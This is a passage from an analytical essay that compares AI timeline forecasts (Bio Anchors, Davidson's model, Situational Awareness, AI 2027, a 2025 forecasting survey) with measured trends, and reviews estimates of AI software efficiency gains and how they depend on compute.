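Correcting software alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years between the first row and the last, and correcting compute alone removes 3.7. These add up to more than 9.9 because each correction removes fewer years once the other has been made.

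These dates differ from the published medians. Cotra's was 2052, ten years later than the date in the first row. The calculation leaves out her model's slower growth after 2025, its limit on total software progress and its very wide range for the compute required. At 2.3× a year, the same increase would take about 33 years, which gives a date close to her median, but largely by luck, because her model also has five years of much faster growth at the start.

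Alexander writes that correcting the software rate alone would have brought Bio Anchors very close to current expectations. The table supports this, but the model does not produce that result, because Cotra limited how much software could improve in total. For her middle neural-network estimate, software progress of 3.0× a year reaches the limit during 2026, and the forecast date remains 2044. Removing the limit as well moves the date to 2032 or 2033.

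### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Alexander took his measured growth rates from John Crox, who in 2025 reran Davidson's model with data from Epoch AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. But Crox had also made one other change besides updating the growth rates.

Crox and Alexander also start from different growth rates for effective compute. Crox gives about 2.5× a year for Davidson's original settings and about 12× for Epoch's data, while Alexander gives 3.6× and 10.7×. The 12× and 10.7× figures both include software growth of about 3× and differ only in raw compute growth, which Crox puts at 4× or slightly more and Alexander at 3.6×.

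Davidson's low figure follows from his settings. World output grows 3% a year, the share spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of those chips used for training grows about 55%. Together, these make spending on training grow 1.9× a year. Software adds about 1.24×, and slowly improving chips account for the small remainder. Davidson's figure is also close to Cotra's 2.3× after 2025, which is another reason to doubt the 3.6×.

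Alexander says that Davidson was close on spending, but Crox's figures suggest a larger gap. Spending on training grew about 2.5× a year, not 1.9×, and that difference compounds to a factor of about four over five years. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about 56% of the growth that Davidson's settings missed, and compute for the other 44%. Davidson gave compute a weight of about 77%, more than its measured share of 56%, but still underestimated how fast compute would grow.

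Crox's second change concerns how much AI can already do. By default, Davidson assumed that full automation of the economy needs about 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and that AI that can do all tasks needs about six orders of magnitude more FLOP than AI that can do 1% of them. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 had used the equivalent of about 10^27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. From that starting point, he estimated that full automation needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's default.

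| Changes to Davidson's settings | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Only the growth rates | late 2034 |
| Only the share of tasks AI can already do | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Changing only the growth rates brings the date forward by five or six years, and changing only the share of tasks brings it forward by about eight. Crox's headline date of 2030 is the average of three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. In the two later scenarios, he also assumed that growth in compute and software would slow, because companies would otherwise have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a single generation of models by about 2030.

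More than half of the shift comes from a judgment about where current AI stands on the way to full automation, rather than from compute or software. The evidence for the 2.5% figure is thin. Crox relied mainly on METR's tests, in which models from late 2024 did about as well as human researchers who worked for four hours on small, self-contained machine-learning problems, and he thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible. In his fastest scenario, which assumed 10%, AI would do every task by the end of 2026, but by that December the scenario had clearly failed.

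Crox also had to make software improve 3× a year in a model where research effort drives that improvement. He kept Davidson's figure of 1.25 doublings of software for each doubling of research effort and assumed that effort had been growing 2.4× a year, since 2.4^1.25 ≈ 3.0. In his version, software progress slows if research effort grows more slowly.

Alexander finds it reassuring that the corrected model gives a date in line with what most people in the field now expect. This agreement is weak support for the date because those people know about the same measurements and often use the same models. One reader of Alexander's post wrote that putting his own values into Cotra's model was a large part of what moved his forecast from about 2050 to about 2030. The agreement shows that the model responds sensibly to its inputs, but not that human-level AI will arrive around 2030.

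### What the critics had objected to

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model mostly repackaged the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, even an absurd requirement eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that this one hardly mattered, because AI seems likely to reach the goal before Moore's law ends. But Nostalgebraist had also noted in passing that some of her results depended on a forecast of algorithmic progress taken from one paper on image classifiers, and that forecast turned out to contain the largest error. His broader point, that a detailed report can depend on one or two weak numbers, holds up well. He did not predict the direction of the error, though, so a reader who accepted his whole argument would have trusted the forecast less without expecting AI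 any sooner.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, and he got the direction right. He also objected to her use of fixed rates, and the twelve-order calculation gives an idea of how much that matters. If Cotra had treated 1.3×, 1.7× and 3.0× as equally likely and kept everything else the same, the calculation would give dates of about 2042, 2038 and 2033, with a third of the probability in the early 2030s. Her published forecast gave only a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. A range of rates would not have corrected her median, but it would have shown readers that a much earlier date was plausible.

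Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejected the method altogether. He distrusted its comparisons with biology and expected researchers to find new ways of using computation that a smooth curve of algorithmic progress would miss. He also argued that advanced AI would arrive before 2050 whether or not deep learning succeeded quickly, because if it didn't, people would look hard for something better.

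Alexander at first concluded that Yudkowsky was right about the date but wrong about the reason, because no new paradigm had appeared. Yudkowsky replied, in comments that Astral Codex Ten later published, that he had never required a new paradigm. He had written that even a modest advance within deep learning would upset the calculation if it cut costs much faster than by half every two years. In his view, reasoning models and reinforcement learning on their reasoning were this kind of advance. He says he foresaw them in the 2010s and kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to them. Alexander revised his post in response.

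Whether reasoning models invalidated Cotra's forecast depends on how large their effect was. Alexander thinks it was probably too small to notice across twelve orders of magnitude. Some critics answer that the effect explains much of the recent speedup. They estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the last. Others defend Cotra by arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long. Whatever its size, the gain came from something Cotra's model had no term for. Yudkowsky predicted that this would happen, but he didn't predict how much it would matter or give a growth rate that could be checked, so it is hard to judge how much better his prediction was than hers.

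Critics also dispute Alexander's defense of the biological comparisons. He argues that the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, and that keeping only the middle one, which assumes tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. The critics reply that averaging helps only when each estimate is a noisy guess at the same quantity. A chain of five rough guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, will typically be off by a factor of

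2^√5 ≈ 4.7

which is good enough for many purposes. But if one of the guesses has no connection to the quantity at all, averaging hides the problem. To these critics, an estimate that adds up the nervous systems of every animal in evolutionary history, most of them tiny worms, is a sign that the procedure for generating estimates had gone wrong. They have a point about the method. Still, the growth rates did more damage than the comparisons, because a mistake in a rate compounds. The software error was a factor of 2.3 a year, which became a factor of about 150 after six years.

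Another explanation, unrelated to compute, is social pressure. One reader suggested that it had more or less settled the conclusion in advance, and that if Cotra had used the correct software rate, she would have adjusted some other number to keep the date respectable. The reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. She also said that the changes came mostly from further thought and conversation, not from events. So she had plenty of room to reach an earlier date in 2020. Alexander disagrees, because only one study of software efficiency in AI existed and her other inputs were mostly right. The reader admitted that the theory is worryingly hard to test. It can explain an error in any input, so it gives no particular reason to expect one in software.

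### Situational Awareness after two years

Aschenbrenner's forecast, published in June 2024, can be checked sooner than Cotra's because it gives growth rates for each year to 2027. A June 2025 audit compared individual models with his trend line for raw compute, which starts at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 and rises by half an order of magnitude a year. Grok 3 was 0.33 to 0.4 orders of magnitude above the line, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 0.2 to 0.5 below it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was about 0.25 below, based on a speculative estimate. Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth was about 0.75 below, but its compute estimate was a minimum.

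The audit found his rate plausible. But the largest confirmed training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, while his trend line implied about 300,000. Total investment was on schedule or slightly ahead, at roughly $320 billion for four large companies in 2025, although not all of that was for AI. Chips were also arriving about as fast as he had predicted, but the largest single training runs were growing somewhat more slowly.

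Software progress was harder to check. The audit listed published improvements since GPT-4 in the procedures that adjust a model during training, in designs that use only part of the network for each input, and in training data. It multiplied their gains to get a total of between 3.6× and 10.8×. Spread over 15 months, that is 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, close to Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.5.

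But GPT-4 came out 27 months before the audit, and the audit used that longer period when it checked compute. Over 27 months, the same gains work out to 1.8× to 2.9× a year, below the 3.2× that Aschenbrenner expected and well above Cotra's 1.3×. Even this range is uncertain, because researchers often report large savings from new training procedures that developers of the largest models never adopt, which would make the true figure lower. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret, which would make it higher.

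The audit also estimated gains from "unhobbling" at about half an order of magnitude a year, with a range from 0.2 to 0.9. It did this by converting improvements in test scores into equivalent compute, a method it described as heuristic.

Two reviews appeared in 2026, both produced with a great deal of help from an AI model. The more recent, from the middle of the year, rated his growth rates as on track, but it relied on the 2025 audit for this and added no new measurements. It found that investment had exceeded his projections and revenue had fallen short. He had roughly projected that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by the middle of 2026, and the most generous estimate that spring was about $60 billion. The review left open his claim that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. The only prediction it judged clearly wrong was that open models would fall behind.

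The growth rates in *Situational Awareness* have held up better than those in Bio Anchors, though *Situational Awareness* forecast three or four years ahead and used much better data. The audits can't show whether it was right to give compute and software equal weight, because the uncertainty about software is too large.

### AI 2027 and the forecasts that ran ahead

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and then, by speeding up AI research, comes to far surpass people. The forecasters graded it themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, they compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. Averaged over categories, progress was between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, which the forecasters round to 65%.

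That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, and counting all 15 equally raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%. The forecasters prefer the lower figure because they don't think compute should dominate the score. They consider compute growth mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest single training run, since they estimate that no company did one in 2025 that was substantially larger than the run behind GPT-4.5. So most of the delay was in other parts of the scenario.

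The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by the middle of 2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, but its annualized revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the scenario's $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

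The other delay concerned feedback, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. AI 2027 projected that this speedup would reach 1.9× by the end of 2026. At the end of 2025, the forecasters estimated that it was only about as large as they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario, because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point. In a randomized trial by METR, open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median doubling of their coding speed, but coding is only one part of research, and researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

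Bio Anchors made the opposite error. Cotra left out feedback, underestimated software and forecast dates that were too late, while the AI 2027 forecasters counted on strong feedback and forecast dates that were too early. But there is less evidence than there seems to be that forecasts err late when they favor compute and early when they favor software. Davidson included feedback too, and his dates still look late because he started from slow growth in both compute and software. Aschenbrenner gave software half the weight and was roughly on schedule. AI 2027 was also too fast on quantities other than feedback. The scenario had AI adding little to the pace of research during 2025, so an overestimate of feedback can't explain why scores on a coding test rose slowly that year.

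If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid phase that AI 2027 placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expect growth in compute and in the number of researchers to slow, so they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Predicting this phase a year or two too early would be a small error compared with the two decades between Bio Anchors and current expectations, but AI 2027 covered less than three years, so there was much less time for it to go wrong. The revisions have also changed direction, as Kokotajlo moved his own forecast for automated coding earlier again after the grading.

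### The 2025 forecasting survey

In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest asked people to predict AI test scores and other outcomes for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analyzed the 421 responses. The questions were about results, which depend on both compute and software, so respondents didn't have to estimate either one.

| Question | Score or value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
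|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

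Forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one, so their errors had no consistent direction. Their largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch infers from the comments that some people ignored the existing trend because they thought the test was hard, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest dangerous abilities. The first mistake resembles the one energy experts made when they forecast a smaller fall in costs than past data implied.

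Forecasters underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the starting figure for OpenAI was outdated, from August 2024. Many respondents assumed growth of two to three times a year. Even from the correct starting value of about $6.4 billion, that would have given at most $19.2 billion, but actual growth was about 4.8 times. Revenue depends on how useful AI is and how many people pay for it, and neither compute nor software measures these directly. It grew faster than expected even by this group, half of whom thought that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would arrive by 2030.

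Forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 predicted a year of test scores slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ajeya Cotra finished third out of 421 participants. A year of test scores seems to be weak evidence about which long-range forecast is right, since people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about how much they mean.

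## How fast AI software efficiency improves

Alexander's correction of Bio Anchors assumes software improves 3.0× a year. If the true rate is 2×, Cotra's error was smaller than Alexander's correction implies, and if it is 10×, even the corrected forecast gives compute too much weight. Premise 3 therefore depends on this rate. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers have to estimate it by comparing models that differ in compute, in software and usually in who made them.

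### Two ways to measure software progress

One method fixes a level of capability and tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach it. Each time a developer reaches that level with less compute, the record falls, and the slope of a line through the records gives the rate of software progress. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. The data in this table are invented, and all five models score just above 50 on the same test.

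| Invented model | Release | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Cheapest so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 10 | Yes |
| B | July 2023 | 5 | Yes |
| C | October 2023 | 7 | No |
| D | January 2024 | 2 | Yes |
| E | January 2025 | 0.4 | Yes |

Model C sets no record, so the analyst drops it. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the best-fit straight line through the other four models falls by 0.71 orders of magnitude a year. Since 10^0.71 ≈ 5.1, software progress in this example is about 5× a year.

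Now suppose that the developer of model A was wasteful and used 40 × 10^24 FLOP. With the same later models, the calculation gives 8.9× a year. This matters in practice because the first model to reach a new level is often one whose developer used a lot of compute to get there. Underestimating a model's compute also distorts the result, since that model is likely to be wrongly counted as a new efficiency record. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that one comparison implies software progress of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

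The other method uses all the models at once, including those that set no record. The analyst writes an equation that relates performance, compute and time, then finds the values that fit the data best. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues start from a scaling law for a model's error L in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the parameters and the training data, and E is the error that would remain no matter how large both became. The exponents α and β set how quickly more parameters and more data reduce the error. If later models make smaller errors than their size and data can explain, the fit attributes the difference to software progress, which the equation represents as factors that multiply N and D. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted the errors of models they had left out of the fit. The version they chose explained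 about 91% of the variation in the held-out data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simpler equation of the same kind:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The slope k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute when the software stays the same, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). If k is estimated too low, the effect of compute is understated and some of the gains from compute are wrongly attributed to software.

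### What researchers have found

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 400 language models, 231 of which had enough data to use. They measured performance by the models' errors on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7× efficiency gain per year. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The published version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or roughly 64× to 1.5× a year.

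Prediction error is a poor guide to what recent models can do, but most other tests become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, assuming that models within a generation differed only in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so software progress was

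e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6× a year

Other methods gave quite different rates on much the same data. Estimating k from every model with known compute lowered the rate to 2.7× a year. They consider this too low because models with more compute also tend to have better software, which makes compute look more useful than it is. Drawing lines through the models that used the least compute gave a median of 10×, with individual lines from 2× to 400×. A plain regression on compute and release date gave 20×, but compute and software rose together, so a regression can hardly separate their effects.

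*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate what it cost to run each model through tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among the best-value models, the price of a given score fell 5× to 10× a year. Part of this came from cheaper chips and part from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, the analysis was limited to models that anyone can download and host, since sellers cannot charge much more than cost for those. Dividing the yearly fall in price for these models by the improvement in hardware, about 1.3× a year, left about 3× a year for software.

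This rate is for inference, not training, and it varies widely with the score. Before any adjustment, the price of achieving the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell by a factor of 1.7.

Aaron Scher measured catch-up progress in late 2025, and Ho includes the result in his list of estimates. Scher took models released from 2023 to 2025 and scored them on an index that averages ten tests. For each score level, he drew a line through the models trained with the least computing power. On the median line, the computing power needed fell 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data came to 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. After considering other research, he settled on 20×, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

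Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on most tests, with about an eleventh of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall about 47-fold in a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so the extra compute needed to run it offsets some of the saving in training.

In February 2026, Ho's own best guess was 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. He acknowledged that these numbers were rough and might change.

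The newest estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is lower, and combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5× a year, with a range of about 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the fall in inference prices, because Tadepalli wants to know how much work AI researchers could do on a fixed stock of chips. The rest goes equally to the 2024 language-model study, a similar study of image recognition, and the part of past gains that does not depend on the scale of training, which was only about 1.1× a year. Without that last estimate, the combined rate is about 3×. In simulations of whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips, uncertainty about this rate mattered more than all the other inputs combined.

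| Estimate | Data | What it measures | Rate a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a fixed prediction error | 2.7× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scores on 38 tests, to 2025 | Training compute for a fixed level of capability | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Prices, April 2024 to November 2025 | Inference cost of a fixed score | About 3× | 1.5× to 6.8× on GPQA Diamond |
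| Scher | Models from 2023 to 2025 | Least training compute for a fixed score | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200×, around a guess of 20× |
| Ho | Judgment based on earlier estimates, 2026 | All training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates, 2026 | Mostly inference cost of a fixed task | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

Studies of the most recent training runs give the highest rates of improvement. Progress may have sped up, but these studies also use test scores and include some of the gains from post-training and distillation, so they measure something different from the other studies.

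### Why the estimates are so uncertain

The studies have little data. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the 6× estimate relies on just 12 Llama models for k. The Llama 2 models alone imply software progress of 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply 20×. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. Scher's lines have a similar problem. Some pass through only two or three record holders, and the slopes range from 2× to 30,000× a year.

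One critic thought that Scher's result came mainly from Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers seemed to have made up for inefficient software with a lot of compute. When Scher excluded those two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, so the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still considered the results too high, but agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress.

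Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a deeper problem with the 2024 study's statistical method, which assumes that all developers had equally good software in a given year. In reality some are ahead, and the quality of their software may affect how much data and compute they choose to use.

This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best software also use the most data, the equation counts gains from software as gains from data, and the estimate of software progress is too low. If good software lets developers use less data, the estimate is too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. The method gave 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

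To judge which case applies, Whitfill compares estimates of β, the exponent for training data. Experiments that hold the software fixed put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 study found about 0.04. Software progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a β nine times too small would make the growth rate about nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate for this would lower it from 2.7× a year to about 1.1×. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

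Developers differ a lot, though. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of 2023 models on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. An equation based only on date would predict that the newer models were more efficient. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay, replied that DeepMind had trained on far more books, which could explain the gap just as well as better algorithms could.

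Test scores can also make software progress look too fast, because developers choose training data partly to raise scores on well-known tests, and test questions sometimes leak into the data. A newer model can then match an older one's score with much less compute and still be worse at other tasks. The 2024 study has the advantage of measuring errors in predicting ordinary text, which are harder to reduce in this way. Ho would lower the estimates only slightly for this reason, because models do generalize beyond the tests to some extent.

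Ignoring post-training can make estimates of software progress too high or too low. If a new model matches an old one with half as much pre-training compute, but its developer uses the other half for reinforcement learning that outsiders don't count, software appears to have become twice as efficient even though total compute hasn't changed. Scher thinks post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in the data, but more recent models such as Grok 4 used much more. The 2024 study leaves out the gains from post-training, so its rate understates how fast software as a whole is improving.

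Researchers could avoid several of these problems by training old and new designs with the same compute and data. Such experiments are expensive, however, and the one large study of this kind had to extrapolate from small models.

### Better data or better algorithms

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most AI software progress, often called "algorithmic progress", comes from better data rather than cleverer training methods. As Ho summarizes the argument, developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages and now use heavily processed text, much of it generated by other AI models for the tasks developers care about. Companies that supply human-written training material earn around a billion dollars a year. Millidge also points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but perform far better.

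Ho finds this plausible partly because the algorithms have changed too little to explain the measured rates. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Its design is better in several ways, but it is hard to see how those changes could add up to a factor of a million. Better data would explain some of the gap, as would gains that grow with the scale of training. Ho is not fully convinced by either explanation, since studies that try to exclude models trained on AI-written text still find very fast progress.

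Millidge proposed a direct test: train an old design and a new one on old data and on new data, with the same compute each time. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment at a large scale. The effects of better designs and better data may also be hard to separate in principle, because some of the best new data consists of reinforcement learning tasks, which would have been useless before developers had a method for learning from them.

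Byrnes divides the gains further. He has no experience of training language models and describes his numbers as rough, but the categories are useful:

- **The core learning algorithm.** Apart from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, he guesses a total gain of about 10× since 2018, or 30% a year.
- **Techniques for handling long inputs.** He considers these very important but cannot put a number on them.
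- **Tuning for particular hardware.** This might give 20× over a careless first attempt, but it has a ceiling, because a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity.
- **Better data.** This includes text by human experts, careful filtering and distillation.
- **New kinds of training and use.** Reasoning, image input and tools add abilities that are hard to express as savings in compute.

His first guess for the core algorithm was 3× to 5×. He raised it after readers listed dozens of recent techniques he had left out, including a training procedure that one reader said gave a twofold gain on its own.

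Forecasters can count gains from hardware tuning twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the speed drops to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They may count this as a 1.5× gain in software, but a forecaster who estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by 60% of their maximum speed has already included it. Byrnes suspects that something like this inflates the estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. Published figures for large training runs from 2019 to 2025 vary between about 30% and 55% of maximum speed with no steady rise, which supports the idea that tuning mostly keeps up with growing systems.

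Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, roughly 600 times less than the approximately $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of the saving, better learning algorithms for 5×, hardware tuning for 2.5× and better data for 8×. He chose these guesses to multiply to 600, so they show only that his breakdown is consistent with the total.

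Without the cheaper hardware, the gain is about 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year. Tuning makes chips run faster without changing the number of FLOP, so removing it as well leaves 40×, or 1.7× a year. This matches the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, and it was also measured on a task that had long since become easy.

The formula for the weight of compute treats data and algorithms the same, so the distinction between them matters less for that weight than for whether software progress will last. Gains from better data may require ever more spending on experts, or computation by larger models to generate the data. These gains may also be largest on abilities that developers already know how to test, so a high measured rate of software progress might be weaker evidence of progress toward new abilities.

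### How much weight this leaves for compute

If training compute grows 3.6× a year, the rate Alexander used, each estimate of software progress implies a different weight for compute.

| Software progress a year | Where the figure comes from | Weight of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | The 2024 study after Whitfill's rough correction | 92% |
| 2× | Low end of Ho's range | 65% |
| 2.5× | Tadepalli's pooled rate | 58% |
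| 3× | The usual rounding of the 2024 study | 54% |
| 6× | Main method of Ho, Denain and colleagues | 42% |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 36% |
| 50× | High end of Ho's range | 25% |

Cotra's inputs imply a weight of about 80% on compute. At the measured growth in compute, that weight would be right only if software improved by about 1.4× a year. Almost every central estimate is well above this, including the one from nanochat. The exceptions are Whitfill's correction and the 1.1× estimate for gains that do not depend on scale. So Cotra and Davidson, whose settings imply about 77%, probably both gave compute too much weight. The size of any error is much less clear, because the right weight could be anywhere from about 25% to 65% within Ho's range alone.

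Tadepalli estimates how much of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete came from software. The main estimate is 46%, which leaves 54% for compute, and two alternative calculations put compute's share at 48% and 60%. These estimates are not fully independent, since they reuse some of the same studies and assume faster growth in compute, but they don't support an 80% share for compute either.

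Other areas of computing show a similar pattern. A review by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues describes two standard types of optimization problem for which hardware became about 20× faster between 2001 and 2020. Better algorithms gave a further 9× speedup for one type and 50× for the other, so hardware's weight was 58% for the first and 43% for the second. In another field, researchers ran modern programs on computers from around 1999 and old programs on modern computers, and both combinations solved about the same number of problems. But these problems are heavily studied, and a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that fewer than half had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size.

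Scher's range of 16× to 60× does not belong in the table, because it measures catch-up progress, which distillation speeds up without directly advancing the frontier. Using 60× in the formula would give compute a weight of 24%, far too low for a forecast of frontier progress.

The top of Ho's range also looks too high as a long-run average for frontier progress. If compute grew 3.6× a year and software efficiency 50×, effective compute would grow 180× a year. Starting in 2020, that rate would have covered the twelve orders of magnitude Alexander assumed and produced human-level AI in 2025. Either software has improved more slowly than that since 2020, or the gap is much larger than Alexander assumed.

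Forecasters who use a rate of about 3×, as Aschenbrenner did, give compute a weight close to 50%, and we can't tell from the evidence whether that is too much. If Ho's best guess of 10× is right, that weight is 18 percentage points too high, and the twelve-order calculation gives a date of about 2028 instead of 2032. If the true rate is 2×, the weight is 11 points too low, and the date moves to 2034.

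## Whether efficiency gains depend on more compute

The weight formula assumes that developers would have found the same efficiency gains without buying more chips. The strongest defense of compute-based forecasting is that this assumption is false. If compute growth produces much of the efficiency gain, then the yearly gains of 3.6× from compute and 3.0× from software are not independent sources of progress, and a forecaster who gives most of the credit to compute may be right.

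Compute could produce efficiency gains in two ways. Some designs save more as training runs get larger, so scaling up increases the benefit of an old idea. Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to new ideas.

### Parallel lines and steeper lines

Better software moves the line to the left on Ho's graph of capability against training compute. If the new line is parallel to the old one, the software cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, so a technique that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. If the new line is steeper, that factor grows with compute.

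Scaling laws express this as an equation. Let L be a model's error in predicting text, L₀ the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and C the training compute. For a given design,

L − L₀ = a × C^(−α)

Suppose that the exponent α is larger for a new design than for an old one. To match a new model trained with compute C, a developer using the old design needs compute proportional to C^(α_new/α_old). The efficiency gain is therefore

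gain(C) = k × C^s, where s = α_new/α_old − 1

When the exponents are equal, s is zero and the efficiency gain is constant. When s is 0.4, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.5, even if nobody invents anything new. Someone who measures software progress by comparing each year's largest model with the old design will record this growth as steady improvement.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

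In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and Besiroglu's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablation experiments on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with its predecessor and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

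Most components had little effect on the compute needed. A newer activation function, which sets how each unit responds to its input, reduced it by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Changes to the schedule for adjusting the model during training reduced it by less than 5%. Moving the step that keeps the model's internal values in a stable range to an earlier point reduced compute by a factor of 1.87, and simplifying that step reduced it by a factor of 1.09. The reductions also overlapped. Multiplied together, the reductions from four of these changes come to a factor of about 3.4, but a model with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times as much compute.

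The researchers then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can look directly at any earlier word. In small training runs of about 10^15 FLOP, the modern Transformer was only 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. After adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and designs that use only part of the network for each input, the researchers could explain a gain of about 60×, leaving a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

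But at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM had grown to 26×. Compute had risen 30-fold and the gain about 4.1-fold, so

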